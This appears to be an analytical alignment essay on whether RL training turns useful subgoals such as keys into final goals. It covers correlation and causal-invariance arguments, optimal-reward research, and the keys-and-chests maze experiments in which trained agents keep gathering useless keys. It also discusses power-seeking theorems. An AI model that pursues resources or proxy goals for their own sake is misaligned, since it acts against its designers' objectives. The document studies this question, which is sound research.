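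The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no quantities. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if knowing one is no help in predicting the other. For a feature X and reward R,

φ = [P(X and R) − P(X)P(R)] / √[P(X)(1 − P(X)) × P(R)(1 − P(R))].

Suppose the goal is always location 1. A beginner earns the reward in 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of episodes, and in all of those it is at location 1 and has the key. For "at location 1", which is true in 0.1 of episodes, the numerator is 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.063 and the denominator is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 0.0765, so φ = 0.82. For "has key", the numerator is 0.07 − 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.021 and the denominator is √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 0.117, so φ = 0.18.

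If we instead draw the goal at random from the ten locations and tell the agent which one it is, the beginner still earns the reward in 0.07 of episodes and has the key in 0.7, so the correlation for the key is still 0.18. But the agent is at location 1 with the reward only if location 1 is the goal, the agent ends there and it has the key, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 of episodes. This equals P(X)P(R), so the correlation for "at location 1" is 0. In episodes where location 1 is the goal, the correlation is still 0.82. In the other episodes it is about −0.09, because an agent at location 1 is certain to miss the reward, and the two effects cancel out.

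When goals are randomized, "at the stated goal" has the same figure, 0.82, that "at location 1" had when the goal was fixed. In each case, the feature is true in 10% of episodes, including every rewarded one.

A skilled agent earns the reward in 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of episodes. For the key, φ = (0.63 − 0.7 × 0.63) / √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.63 × 0.37) = 0.189 / 0.221 = 0.85. For the stated goal, φ = (0.63 − 0.9 × 0.63) / √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.63 × 0.37) = 0.063 / 0.145 = 0.43.

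| Correlation with reward | Beginner, goal fixed | Beginner, goal randomized | Skilled, goal fixed | Skilled, goal randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has key | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| At location 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| At the stated goal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Randomizing the goal therefore stops features tied to one particular goal from predicting reward. It doesn't raise the key's correlation with reward. Afterwards, the key is the only feature in the table that predicts reward without reference to the stated goal.

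### Skill and the size of the correlation

The key's correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.85 because the agent gets better at reaching the goal, not because the goal varies. If k is the probability of getting the key and p the probability of ending at the goal location, the formulas simplify to

φ(key) = √[p(1 − k) / (1 − kp)] and φ(stated goal) = √[k(1 − p) / (1 − kp)].

Reward correlates more strongly with whichever requirement the agent fails more often, so the key has the higher correlation whenever p is greater than k. A beginner usually has the key but is usually in the wrong place, so its success depends mostly on its location. A skilled agent is nearly always in the right place, so it fails mostly because it lacks the key.

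The key's correlation with reward reaches 1 only if p is 1, meaning the agent never misses the goal. For any lower p, the correlation falls as the agent gets the key more reliably. With k at 0.99 and p at 0.9, the correlation is 0.29 for the key and 0.95 for the stated goal. If the agent gets the key in every episode, the key's correlation with reward is undefined because having the key never varies.

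These correlations matter because reinforcement learning works from the agent's own episodes. In a very simple agent, one parameter could set the log-odds of getting the key and another the log-odds of reaching the goal location. Average reward is kp, and its slope with respect to the key parameter is k(1 − k)p, which is also the numerator of the key's phi coefficient. For a beginner, the slope is 0.021 for the key and 0.063 for the goal location, so training increases the location parameter faster. For a skilled agent, the slopes are 0.189 and 0.063, so training increases the key parameter faster.

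This makes the argument for convergent final goals less straightforward. With a fixed goal, an agent can soon learn the way to location 1, and after that, having the key adds about 0.9 to its expected reward. With a random goal, an agent that hasn't yet learned to read the announcement has at best a one in ten chance of choosing the right location, so the key adds only 0.1. In this example, randomizing the goal could delay the point at which training strongly reinforces getting the key. The key's correlation with reward is the same under all ten goals, so it is consistent, as the argument by Ngo and colleagues requires, but it is weak until the agent learns to read the announcement.

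### Necessary but not sufficient

When the agent has the key, it earns the reward with probability only p. The intuition that the key is perfectly linked to reward comes from confusing this with the probability that the agent had the key given that it earned the reward, which is 1.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) names two related quantities. The probability of necessity is how often removing a feature would change the outcome, when both the feature and the outcome are present. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the outcome, when both are absent. The key's probability of necessity is 1 for any agent, because no agent gets the reward without it. Its probability of sufficiency is 0.1 for a beginner and 0.9 for a skilled agent, because being given a key helps only if the agent is already in the right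 place. Being at the stated goal is also necessary, and its probability of sufficiency is 0.7.

Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from language models, the word "not". A program needs to take the word into account when deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, but the word alone isn't enough to establish a contradiction. They contrast this with a director's name in a film review, which doesn't affect whether the review is favourable.

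Their experiments show that removing a correlation affects these two kinds of feature differently. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and balanced the training examples so that a chosen feature no longer predicted the answer. They then measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the feature from the model's internal activity. For an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added, the score fell from 47.6 to 10.2. For word overlap between the two sentences, which matters to the answer but doesn't determine it, the score barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the information about word overlap from the model's representations, but only slightly when they deleted the information about punctuation.

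In an artificial task, the correct answer depended on whether the first two symbols in a sequence matched, and it was reversed whenever the symbol 2 appeared. The presence of a 2 could therefore be uncorrelated with the answer yet necessary for working it out. The network still clearly represented whether a 2 was present.

The same is largely true of "at location 1" once the goal is random. Its correlation with reward is 0, but an agent that reads the stated goal still has to recognize location 1 when it is told to go there. A correlation of 0 therefore shows only that the feature is useless on its own. Similarly, a network may represent keys or locations without the agent valuing them for their own sake, since a robot that fetches the card purely as a means still has to recognize a card.

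Joshi and colleagues also explain why it is hard to test how a model uses a necessary feature. Removing the feature should change the model's answer, so a changed answer isn't evidence of a fault. The tester has to keep the feature and alter its surroundings, which can introduce other difficulties. One model scored 56.2 per cent on one set of sentence pairs with misleadingly high overlap and 93.6 per cent on another. Similarly, hiding the keycard and watching deliveries fail doesn't show whether the robot values the card for its own sake.

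### Predicting reward without reading the goal

Suppose that part of a network estimates how well an episode will go from the state alone, without using the stated goal. This might happen early in training, before the network has learned what the announcement means. Let V(s, g) be the value of state s when the goal is g, and let f(s) be an estimate that doesn't depend on g. The least-squares method chooses f to minimize the average squared error. For a single state, if the state itself carries no information about the goal, that error is

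E_g[(V(s, g) − f(s))²] = E_g[V(s, g)²] − 2f(s)E_g[V(s, g)] + f(s)².

The derivative with respect to f(s) is 2f(s) − 2E_g[V(s, g)]. Setting it to zero gives

f(s) = E_g[V(s, g)].

The best estimate that ignores the goal is therefore the state's value averaged over all the goals. The result is the same if the network learns from returns, the actual discounted totals of reward, instead of from V, because randomness in individual episodes adds an error that no choice of f can reduce. As Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the best predictor under squared error is always a conditional average.

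In the ten-location example, suppose the agent has either got a key or failed to, but hasn't yet set off. With a key, V(s, g) is p for every goal, so the average f(s) is 0.1 for a beginner and 0.9 for a skilled agent. Without a key, it is 0. If the agent is instead at location 1 with the key and the episode is about to end, V(s, g) is 1 for one goal and 0 for the other nine, so f(s) is 0.1. An estimate that ignores the goal is therefore higher when the agent has a key, but at the end of the episode it is the same at all ten locations, so it can't be used to choose where to go.

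Which features still predict reward depends on the set of goals. If location 1 were the goal in half of the episodes, being there with the key would have an average value of 0.5, and that goal-specific proxy would predict reward again. If the key worked at only five of the ten locations, its average value at the start would be half as large. The function f(s) measures how useful a feature is across goals.

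In real training, a skilled agent's location is evidence of its goal, because the agent probably went there for a reason. The best estimate of reward therefore averages over the goals that are likely given the state. That estimate is 0.9 for a skilled agent that ends at location 1 with the key, and by symmetry it is also 0.9 for one that ends at any other location with the key. Having the key therefore still predicts reward, but location doesn't.

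The power of a state, in the theorem that Ngo and colleagues cite, is nearly the same average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write it as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions R and V*_R(s) is the value of the state to an agent that acts optimally for R. Apart from the use of optimal values, two adjustments distinguish this from f(s). They subtract the reward for the current state, since the agent has no control over being there already, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. (An appendix relaxes the assumption of optimal behaviour.)

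In one example, each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay for ever, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Similarly, a key gives the agent access to ten possible rewards instead of none.

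Turner and colleagues point out that their measure of power depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be at one particular dead end, that dead end has the greatest power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* deals with this by treating the random goal as an expression of ignorance, which favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences. In goal randomization, by contrast, designers pick the list of goals. If every goal on the list requires a key, keys have high average value in that training environment, whatever they would be worth to an agent with some other goal.

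A high average value also doesn't imply that the agent has adopted the key as a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. E_g[V(s, g)] is evidence for the first claim. An agent that cares only about the stated goal and accurately predicts its own success will assign the same high values to states in which it has a key.

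### Two objectives with the same training behaviour

Suppose two agents are trained with the same reward, which they receive only for reaching g. The first agent's objective gives a value of 1 to reaching g. The second agent's objective does too, but adds 0.2 for picking up a key.

Suppose that all ten locations are locked, the building has exactly one key, and there is enough time to use it. Every route to g then requires the key. The maximum score is 1 under the plain objective and 1.2 under the one with the bonus, and fetching the key and going straight to g achieves both. The bonus adds 0.2 to every successful plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best. The two agents therefore behave identically and earn the same reward in training, which provides no basis for favouring either objective. This is true for each of the ten goals, so it is also true when the goal is random.

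The match depends on the details. If there were a second key, an agent with a bonus for each key might collect it, and the delay could reduce its reward. If the doors were already open, or too little time remained to reach g, only the agent with the bonus would have a reason to get the key.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity for algorithms that try to infer a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour. They prove that even a complete description of optimal behaviour in one environment identifies the reward function only up to changes that leave the optimal actions the same.

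The best-known change of this kind is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 0.2 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, including when the episode is over. The agent gains about 0.2 when it picks up the key but loses all of it by the end, so the bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. An agent with this objective would ignore the key if the doors were open.

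The agent keeps the plain bonus of 0.2, so the bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged only where the agent needs the key anyway. In training, an observer can't tell whether the agent has no bonus, a bonus that is later taken back, or one it keeps, but only a bonus it keeps makes the key a final goal.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward function can fit the original environment perfectly and yet, in a changed environment, imply almost any preference between actions whose consequences differ from those in the original. The result assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. It is also a worst-case result, because it shows that such reward functions exist, not that a learning algorithm is likely to settle on one. Applying it to an agent's goals is an analogy, since the theorem concerns algorithms that infer rewards from data. Still, it means that perfect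 behaviour in the locked building guarantees very little about behaviour in an unlocked one.

Data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. Training on ten goals helps to distinguish "reach location 1" from "reach the stated goal", but not "reach the stated goal" from the same objective with a bonus for getting the key, because getting the key helps with all ten goals.

### Why a search for stable relationships keeps the key

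Machine-learning researchers have developed methods for discarding accidental correlations, and one of these might be hoped to discard the key. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an influential one, invariant risk minimization. They imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows are on grass. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90 per cent in another's, the difference is a clue that grass isn't part of what makes something a cow. Ordinary training pools the photographs, which hides this difference.

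Their method keeps the data from each environment separate and looks for a representation of the input from which the same predictor is the best possible in every environment. As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) explains, ordinary training only minimizes total error across the environments, and a predictor can keep that total low by doing well in some and badly in others.

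Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The amount of random variation in X₁ and Y differs between two environments. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments, while the best multiplier for predicting Y from X₂ is about 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other. Their method therefore keeps X₁, the cause, and drops X₂, the effect, even though X₂ predicts Y very well in both environments.

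To apply this to the ten locations, treat each goal as an environment:

- An agent at location 1 earns the reward with probability 0.7 if location 1 is the goal, and never otherwise. This relationship is unstable, and the method should drop it.
- An agent with the key earns the reward with probability p, whichever location is the goal. An agent without it never does. This relationship is stable.
- An agent that has the key and is at the stated goal always earns the reward. This relationship is stable too, and it predicts the reward perfectly.

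The method also favors low prediction error, and keeping the key lowers that error. A predictor that used only "at the stated goal" would have an average squared error of 0.021 for a beginner and 0.189 for a skilled agent, instead of 0.

Making the goals more varied doesn't change this. If some locations are harder to reach than others, p differs from goal to goal, and the key alone no longer has a stable relationship with reward. But the key and the stated goal together still do, so the method would reject "has key" as a complete explanation but keep it as part of one.

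This is how the method is meant to work. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that a predictor is invariant across all the environments they allow only if it relies on the direct causes of what it predicts. In this example, the key is a direct cause of reward. The allowed environments can differ in almost anything except how those causes produce the outcome. A building with unlocked doors breaks that rule because the reward there no longer depends on having a key.

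In the delivery robot's corridor, the card leads to reward less directly. It opens a door, the robot goes in, and the robot earns the reward only by handing over the parcel. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to reinforcement learning and shows that indirect causes have to stay as well. In CartPole, a standard task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities, because these determine where the cart and pole will be next. The method keeps everything that leads causally to reward and drops things like the wallpaper in a kitchen where a robot is washing dishes. The paper's theorem assumes that all the environments share one reward function, so it covers random goals only if the stated goal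 counts as part of the state.

These methods can also keep features they should drop. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all of the training data and an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. It comes close to satisfying the method's requirement, but in a sufficiently different environment it makes the same mistakes as the ordinary predictor. Fixing this would help with green doors and grassy fields, but not with the key, because the robot needs information about keys to do its job. Even an ideal version of the method would keep that information, so the robot could still learn to pursue keys for their own sake.

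### Is the link spurious?

Ngo and colleagues call the link between resources and reward a "spurious correlation", but that label doesn't fit the key in the usual statistical sense. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, describes them as coincidental or due to an outside variable that affects both quantities, and the key's correlation with reward is neither.

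Machine-learning researchers often use the word "spurious" more loosely. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that they frequently refer to spurious correlations without formally defining them. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4 per cent) used a causal definition. The others tended to call a correlation spurious if it was irrelevant to the task (36 per cent of papers), if it failed to hold for new data (44 per cent), if a person wouldn't have relied on it (18 per cent) or if relying on it could do harm (28 per cent). Some papers used more than one of these standards.

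Whether the key counts as spurious depends on the standard. It is relevant to the task, and any sensible person would use it. Relying on it might be harmful if the agent came to want keys for their own sake, which seems closest to what worries Ngo and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. By that definition, the key would score 0.9 for a beginner and 0.1 for a skilled agent. Even the stated goal would score 0.3, and they admit that their definition may be too strict.

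Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. By that standard, whether a feature still predicts reward depends on where the agent will work. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who appeal to new data rarely specify which data they mean, and that no correlation could hold under every possible condition. The key will still predict reward in any building with the same locks, but not in one without locks.

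## Why would an agent value a subgoal for itself?

Reward alone can't explain why training would make a robot want keycards for their own sake, because a robot that wants them only to open locked doors can earn just as much. One possible explanation is that a limited learner does better if it finds useful steps rewarding as well as the final result. An agent might also learn that cards predict reward and keep valuing them after they stop being useful. But an agent that understands locks may do neither, because it can work out when it needs a card.

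### Searching for the best reward function

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) separated reward from what they call fitness, a measure of how well the agent's whole life went. Reinforcement learning usually combines the two. For an animal, fitness might be its number of offspring, while reward is more like the pleasure of eating. They then asked which reward function would lead a given learner to the highest fitness.

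To score a candidate reward function r, they draw an environment E from a distribution P, put a new learner A in it, and let the learner adapt to r for a whole lifetime. This produces a history h, whose fitness is F(h). The best reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max_r E[F(h)], with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩.

The candidate reward functions include one that rewards fitness directly, so the best candidate does at least as well as that one. The best candidate can do better if the learner has a short life, learns inefficiently, or can't observe everything it needs to know.

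Their main experiment used a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the four corners each held a box, which made six possible environments, and the boxes stayed put for the agent's whole life. When the agent opened a box, the box stood half open for one step, and the agent had to eat any food inside immediately or the food escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and left it satiated for one step, and it was hungry the rest of the time.

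The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box, but not on the agent's location. In one condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness.

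In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals over a lifetime than the best function that depended only on eating. It gave these rewards:

| State | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
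| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food was available throughout, a hungry agent received a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before it had eaten anything. When food was delayed, the reward for a half-open box was slightly negative, but it was still 0.04 higher than the −0.05 a step the agent received in every other hungry state. The best reward function based only on eating ignored the state of the boxes. With food available throughout, it gave 0.7 for being satiated and −0.005 for being hungry.

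The difference was most striking when the food came late. Agents with the best reward function learned to find and open the boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. They also ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. But too much interest in boxes was harmful. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those agents didn't stop to eat.

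Opening boxes helped in all six environments, and the best reward function rewarded it. The boxes' locations differed between environments, so each agent had to learn them for itself. The keycard and the green door differ in the same way. But the experiment varied the layout rather than the agents' goal, which was always to eat.

An earlier experiment comes closer to the locked corridor because it included a resource that was useful only as a means. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), agents gained fitness only by eating, but they couldn't eat while thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone included a penalty for thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best. Larger rewards for not being thirsty kept some agents well supplied with water but left them too little time to eat. The best strength of the desire for water therefore depended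 on the environment, and the same desire could be far too strong where thirsty agents can eat.

### Learning a reward for keys

Testing every candidate is practical only for small sets of reward functions. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used a program that evolved reward functions for the food-and-water task. The program found a better function than the exhaustive search had, and adding up to four irrelevant inputs hardly slowed it down. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a way to improve the reward function in small steps during the agent's life.

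Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and made the reward function a neural network. Each lifetime began with a new task and an untrained agent. The agent updated its policy using only the network's rewards. The training algorithm adjusted the network to increase the task reward that the agent collected over its lifetime. Tracing a reward's effects through thousands of policy updates would have taken too much computation, so the algorithm traced them through a limited number of updates and used a prediction for the rest.

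In a task called Key-Box, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open one of three boxes. The boxes' values changed from one lifetime to the next, and one box could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The key itself was worth 0, and the researchers moved the key, the boxes and the agent to random places before every episode. Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't learn to open any box. Agents trained with the reward network explored almost optimally, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the network had captured the need for the key.

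This resembles goal randomization more closely than the earlier experiments do, because the best box varied while the key was always necessary. It still doesn't show that the agents wanted keys for their own sake, since there were no unlocked boxes to test this with. The network could also base its rewards on everything that had happened in the agent's life so far. In another task, it rewarded agents for visiting new places only until they found a hidden goal. A reward for keys could likewise depend on what had already happened.

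### Why ordinary training is different

In all of these experiments, the researchers searched for a reward function. Ordinary training keeps the reward function fixed and adjusts the policy's internal numbers, or weights. In the corridor example, the reward program gives 1 for a delivery and nothing for a card, and training the robot won't change this. If training can instil final goals because they help agents perform better, as Ngo argues, those goals must form inside the policy.

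The agents in these experiments also began each life with no knowledge of their surroundings. A reward for opening boxes was the only way to pass on the fact that boxes matter. Ordinary training instead keeps the policy from one episode to the next, so the policy can store such facts directly, for example as a tendency to fetch a card when the door is locked.

Zheng and colleagues compared their reward network with RL², a method that trains a policy with memory across whole lifetimes, without a separate reward network. RL² did better on the tasks it had trained for, because its agents started each lifetime already knowing how to move around and reach goals. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the RL² policy did poorly because it had stored how to act under the original controls. The reward network could still train new agents to use the reversed controls, because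 it had stored what to achieve.

An agent can therefore learn to use a subgoal well without a built-in reward for it. A stored goal may still help when the means of reaching it change. RL² also suggests how ordinary training could resemble evolution. After training, an RL² policy adapts to a new task through its memory while its weights stay fixed. If those weights contained something that worked like a reward for keys, it would persist as the policy adapted. The comparison measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether the weights contained anything like this.

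### When a predictor of reward becomes rewarding

Ordinary training could also make a subgoal attractive through the value function. Psychologists have described a similar process in animals. If a sound regularly comes before food, which is a primary reward, the sound can become rewarding too, as a secondary reward. Singh and colleagues compare secondary rewards to a value function, because an agent that acts on its value function heads for states from which it expects reward.

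In the ten-location building, a skilled agent's value function gives 0.9 for having a key and 0 for not having one. Suppose someone unlocks all the doors. The agent will now succeed nine times out of ten with or without a key, but its value function still assigns a higher value to having one, so the agent may go out of its way to get one. An accurate value function would take the state of the doors into account. But if the doors were locked throughout training, learning to do that would not have improved the network's predictions.

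Further learning can correct the mistake. Suppose that after each episode the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. After 22 episodes without a key, the average gap between the two values falls from 0.9 to about 0.09. This works only if the agent sometimes goes without a key, because an agent that always fetches one first never gets the evidence it needs. If the agent stops learning when training ends, the gap won't close.

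In animals, secondary rewards fade unless the primary reward keeps following them. The appeal of exploring doesn't seem to depend on such pairing. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring unfamiliar places to eating, and even crossed electrified grids to explore. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything else they want. For these reasons, Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, reject the view that doing something for its own sake is just a response to secondary reward. They think evolution built in the reward for exploring.

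The experiment with delayed food shows why it matters that the built-in reward for opening boxes did not fade. If a designer had instead given the agent a high initial estimate of the value of opening boxes, the agent would have been encouraged to try them but would have found nothing inside for 10,000 steps. Unless that estimate faded very slowly, the agent would have lost interest before the food appeared.

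By this standard, a keycard in ordinary training is a secondary reward. The program never rewards the robot for having a card, so the card's value comes entirely from the deliveries that follow. If training continues in an unlocked building and the robot sometimes goes without a card, its interest in cards should fade. The value function could therefore explain why an agent pursues a subgoal for a while after it stops being useful, or indefinitely if the agent no longer learns. It less convincingly explains a desire that would survive further training.

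A mistaken value function also doesn't have to affect behaviour. In many systems, it only helps train the policy, which then chooses actions without it. In CoinRun, for example, the agent ran straight past the spot where its value function was highest.

### Does a capable agent need the extra desire?

Economists have asked a similar question about why people evolved to enjoy food and sex instead of caring only about having descendants. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an agent that decides whether to accept an option, such as food that is dangerous to get. The agent succeeds, meaning it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it doesn't. It values success at 1 and gets an extra utility y just for accepting. It accepts whenever y + δ > 0, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

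An agent with perfect information does best when y is 0. Suppose that y is 0.05 and that accepting would lower the chance of success from 0.63 to 0.60. The agent correctly estimates δ as −0.03, but it accepts anyway because 0.05 − 0.03 is positive. If the agent instead always underestimated the benefit of accepting by 0.05, the same extra utility would exactly correct the error. Samuelson and Swinkels show that, apart from special cases, valuing only the outcome is best if and only if the agent processes its information flawlessly.

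The extra utility should also cover only the benefits that the agent doesn't already understand. An agent that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well. Similarly, a robot that wants to deliver parcels and understands locks doesn't need to want keycards. It can work out each time whether a card would help, so an extra desire for cards could only make it fetch cards it doesn't need.

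In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how the benefit of an extra reward changes as an agent plans further ahead. A simulated bird lived on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see the worm, but from some positions it had to plan eight steps ahead to find a way to eat it. The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird hadn't tried recently, so that it would explore systematically when the worm was too far away to plan for.

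With no planning, the bird moved at random and the extra reward made no difference. The reward also made no difference with eight or more steps of planning, because the bird could already find the best route. In between, the reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that extra rewards generally become less useful as agents become less limited. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) explains why they do not help an agent without limits. Such an agent already does as well as possible when it pursues the designer's objective, so no other reward function can do better.

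This suggests that training is less likely to produce extra desires in more capable agents. But how limited an agent is depends on its task. Planning eight steps ahead was enough on a nine-square grid, and an agent running a company would have to plan much further ahead. An extra reward also helped most at intermediate planning depths, so improving a very weak agent could at first make such a reward more useful.

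An agent that can plan far ahead may still be limited in other ways. In another version of the experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as necessary, but it could see the worm only after reaching it, and it didn't keep track of which corridors it had just checked. With a reward only for eating, it got stuck and ate almost nothing. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.989 to trying neglected actions and 0.147 to eating. With that function, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.0060 for a bird that moved at random and 0.1153 for one that kept track of where the worm could be.

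The best reward function also depends on how long the agent has to learn, even when the designer's preferences stay the same. Sorg simulated an agent that could either eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, which were worth 1 each but took longer to learn to catch. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and penalised eating fish, because the agent wouldn't have had time to benefit from learning to fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms.

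### Habits that save work

Even an agent that can work out why it needs a card might do better not to work it out every time. Samuelson and Swinkels note that cognitive power places heavy demands on humans, whose brains use a lot of energy and take years to develop, and whose large heads make childbirth dangerous. Artificial planners also need more computation to plan further ahead. If an agent has five possible actions and compares every sequence of them, planning two steps further ahead gives it 25 times as many sequences to compare. An extra reward that works as well as those two steps would save that extra computation.

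However, an agent can save computation without acquiring a final goal. The robot could store a simple rule, such as "if the door is locked and I have no card, get one". This rule is quick to apply and gives the robot no reason to get a card when the doors are open. A stored goal becomes more useful if the card is in a different place each day, because the robot can then plan how to get it without reconsidering why it needs the card. Even then, the robot only has to pursue that goal when a door is locked.

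The counter-reply is more persuasive if every door in training is locked. Checking the door then never changes what the robot should do, so a robot that skips the check saves a little work and loses no reward. Without the check, it seeks cards unconditionally. It is unclear how much a neural network would gain from skipping the check. Many networks do the same amount of computation for every action, so they wouldn't run faster, although the simpler behaviour might be easier to learn. An agent that reasons at length before acting could save time.

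### Curiosity and other human drives

Human drives are the most familiar example of useful things becoming desirable in themselves. People are often curious about things of no practical use to them, and they enjoy food without thinking about survival. Samuelson and Swinkels explain why evolution might produce desires like these instead of relying on knowledge. Mutations can easily make people like carrots slightly more or less, and natural selection then favours the preference that works best. Evolving an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be much harder, because there are vastly more ways to get that wrong.

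Genes affect what people find rewarding, but they can't pass on what each person learns during life, so inherited desires have to make up for the missing knowledge. Trained networks don't have this problem, because training adjusts the policy directly and keeps what it has learned. A language model trained on a large amount of text already has extensive information about what keys and money are for. Human curiosity is therefore good evidence that evolution can turn a useful means into a lasting desire, but much weaker evidence that training a network would do the same.

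## Have trained agents pursued a subgoal after it stopped being useful?

In at least one small maze game, trained agents kept pursuing a subgoal after it stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues built the game from an idea that Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019. The maze contains keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys.

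### Keys and chests

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half of the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This lowered its discounted reward, because a chest opened later counts for less.

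The game displays the keys in the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those keys while chests remained unopened.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to gather keys partly because it gathers keys more often than it opens chests, and gathering keys still correlates with reward. The game gives no reward for a key, but picking one up raises the value function's prediction of future reward, and their training method reinforces actions that raise this prediction.

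It is hard to tell how strongly the agent was drawn to keys, partly because the paper doesn't report how many surplus keys it collected. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, spending 20 extra steps on a key lowers the value of the next chest by only about 2 per cent, so even a weak attraction could produce this behaviour.

The attempts to reach the inventory also raise doubts about whether the agent valued having keys, since the inventory only showed pictures of keys it already had. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current screen. A rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" would explain both the detours and the attempts to reach the inventory. Gathering keys still counts as a goal in Shah and colleagues' behavioural sense, but the experiment doesn't establish the internal planning that Ngo and colleagues require.

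### How many surplus keys it takes to correct the agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game on a small grid. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so gathering every key wastes time only in the second kind. The researchers varied the share of 10-key levels from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, and also tested zero and 100 per cent for comparison. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels put too much effort into keys when the share was below about 10 per cent.

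That is more than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels largely corrected the agent. One likely reason is that an agent can still open chests after gathering too many keys. If it loses a third of its reward in each surplus-key level, and such levels make up 1 per cent of training, its average reward falls by only about 0.3 per cent.

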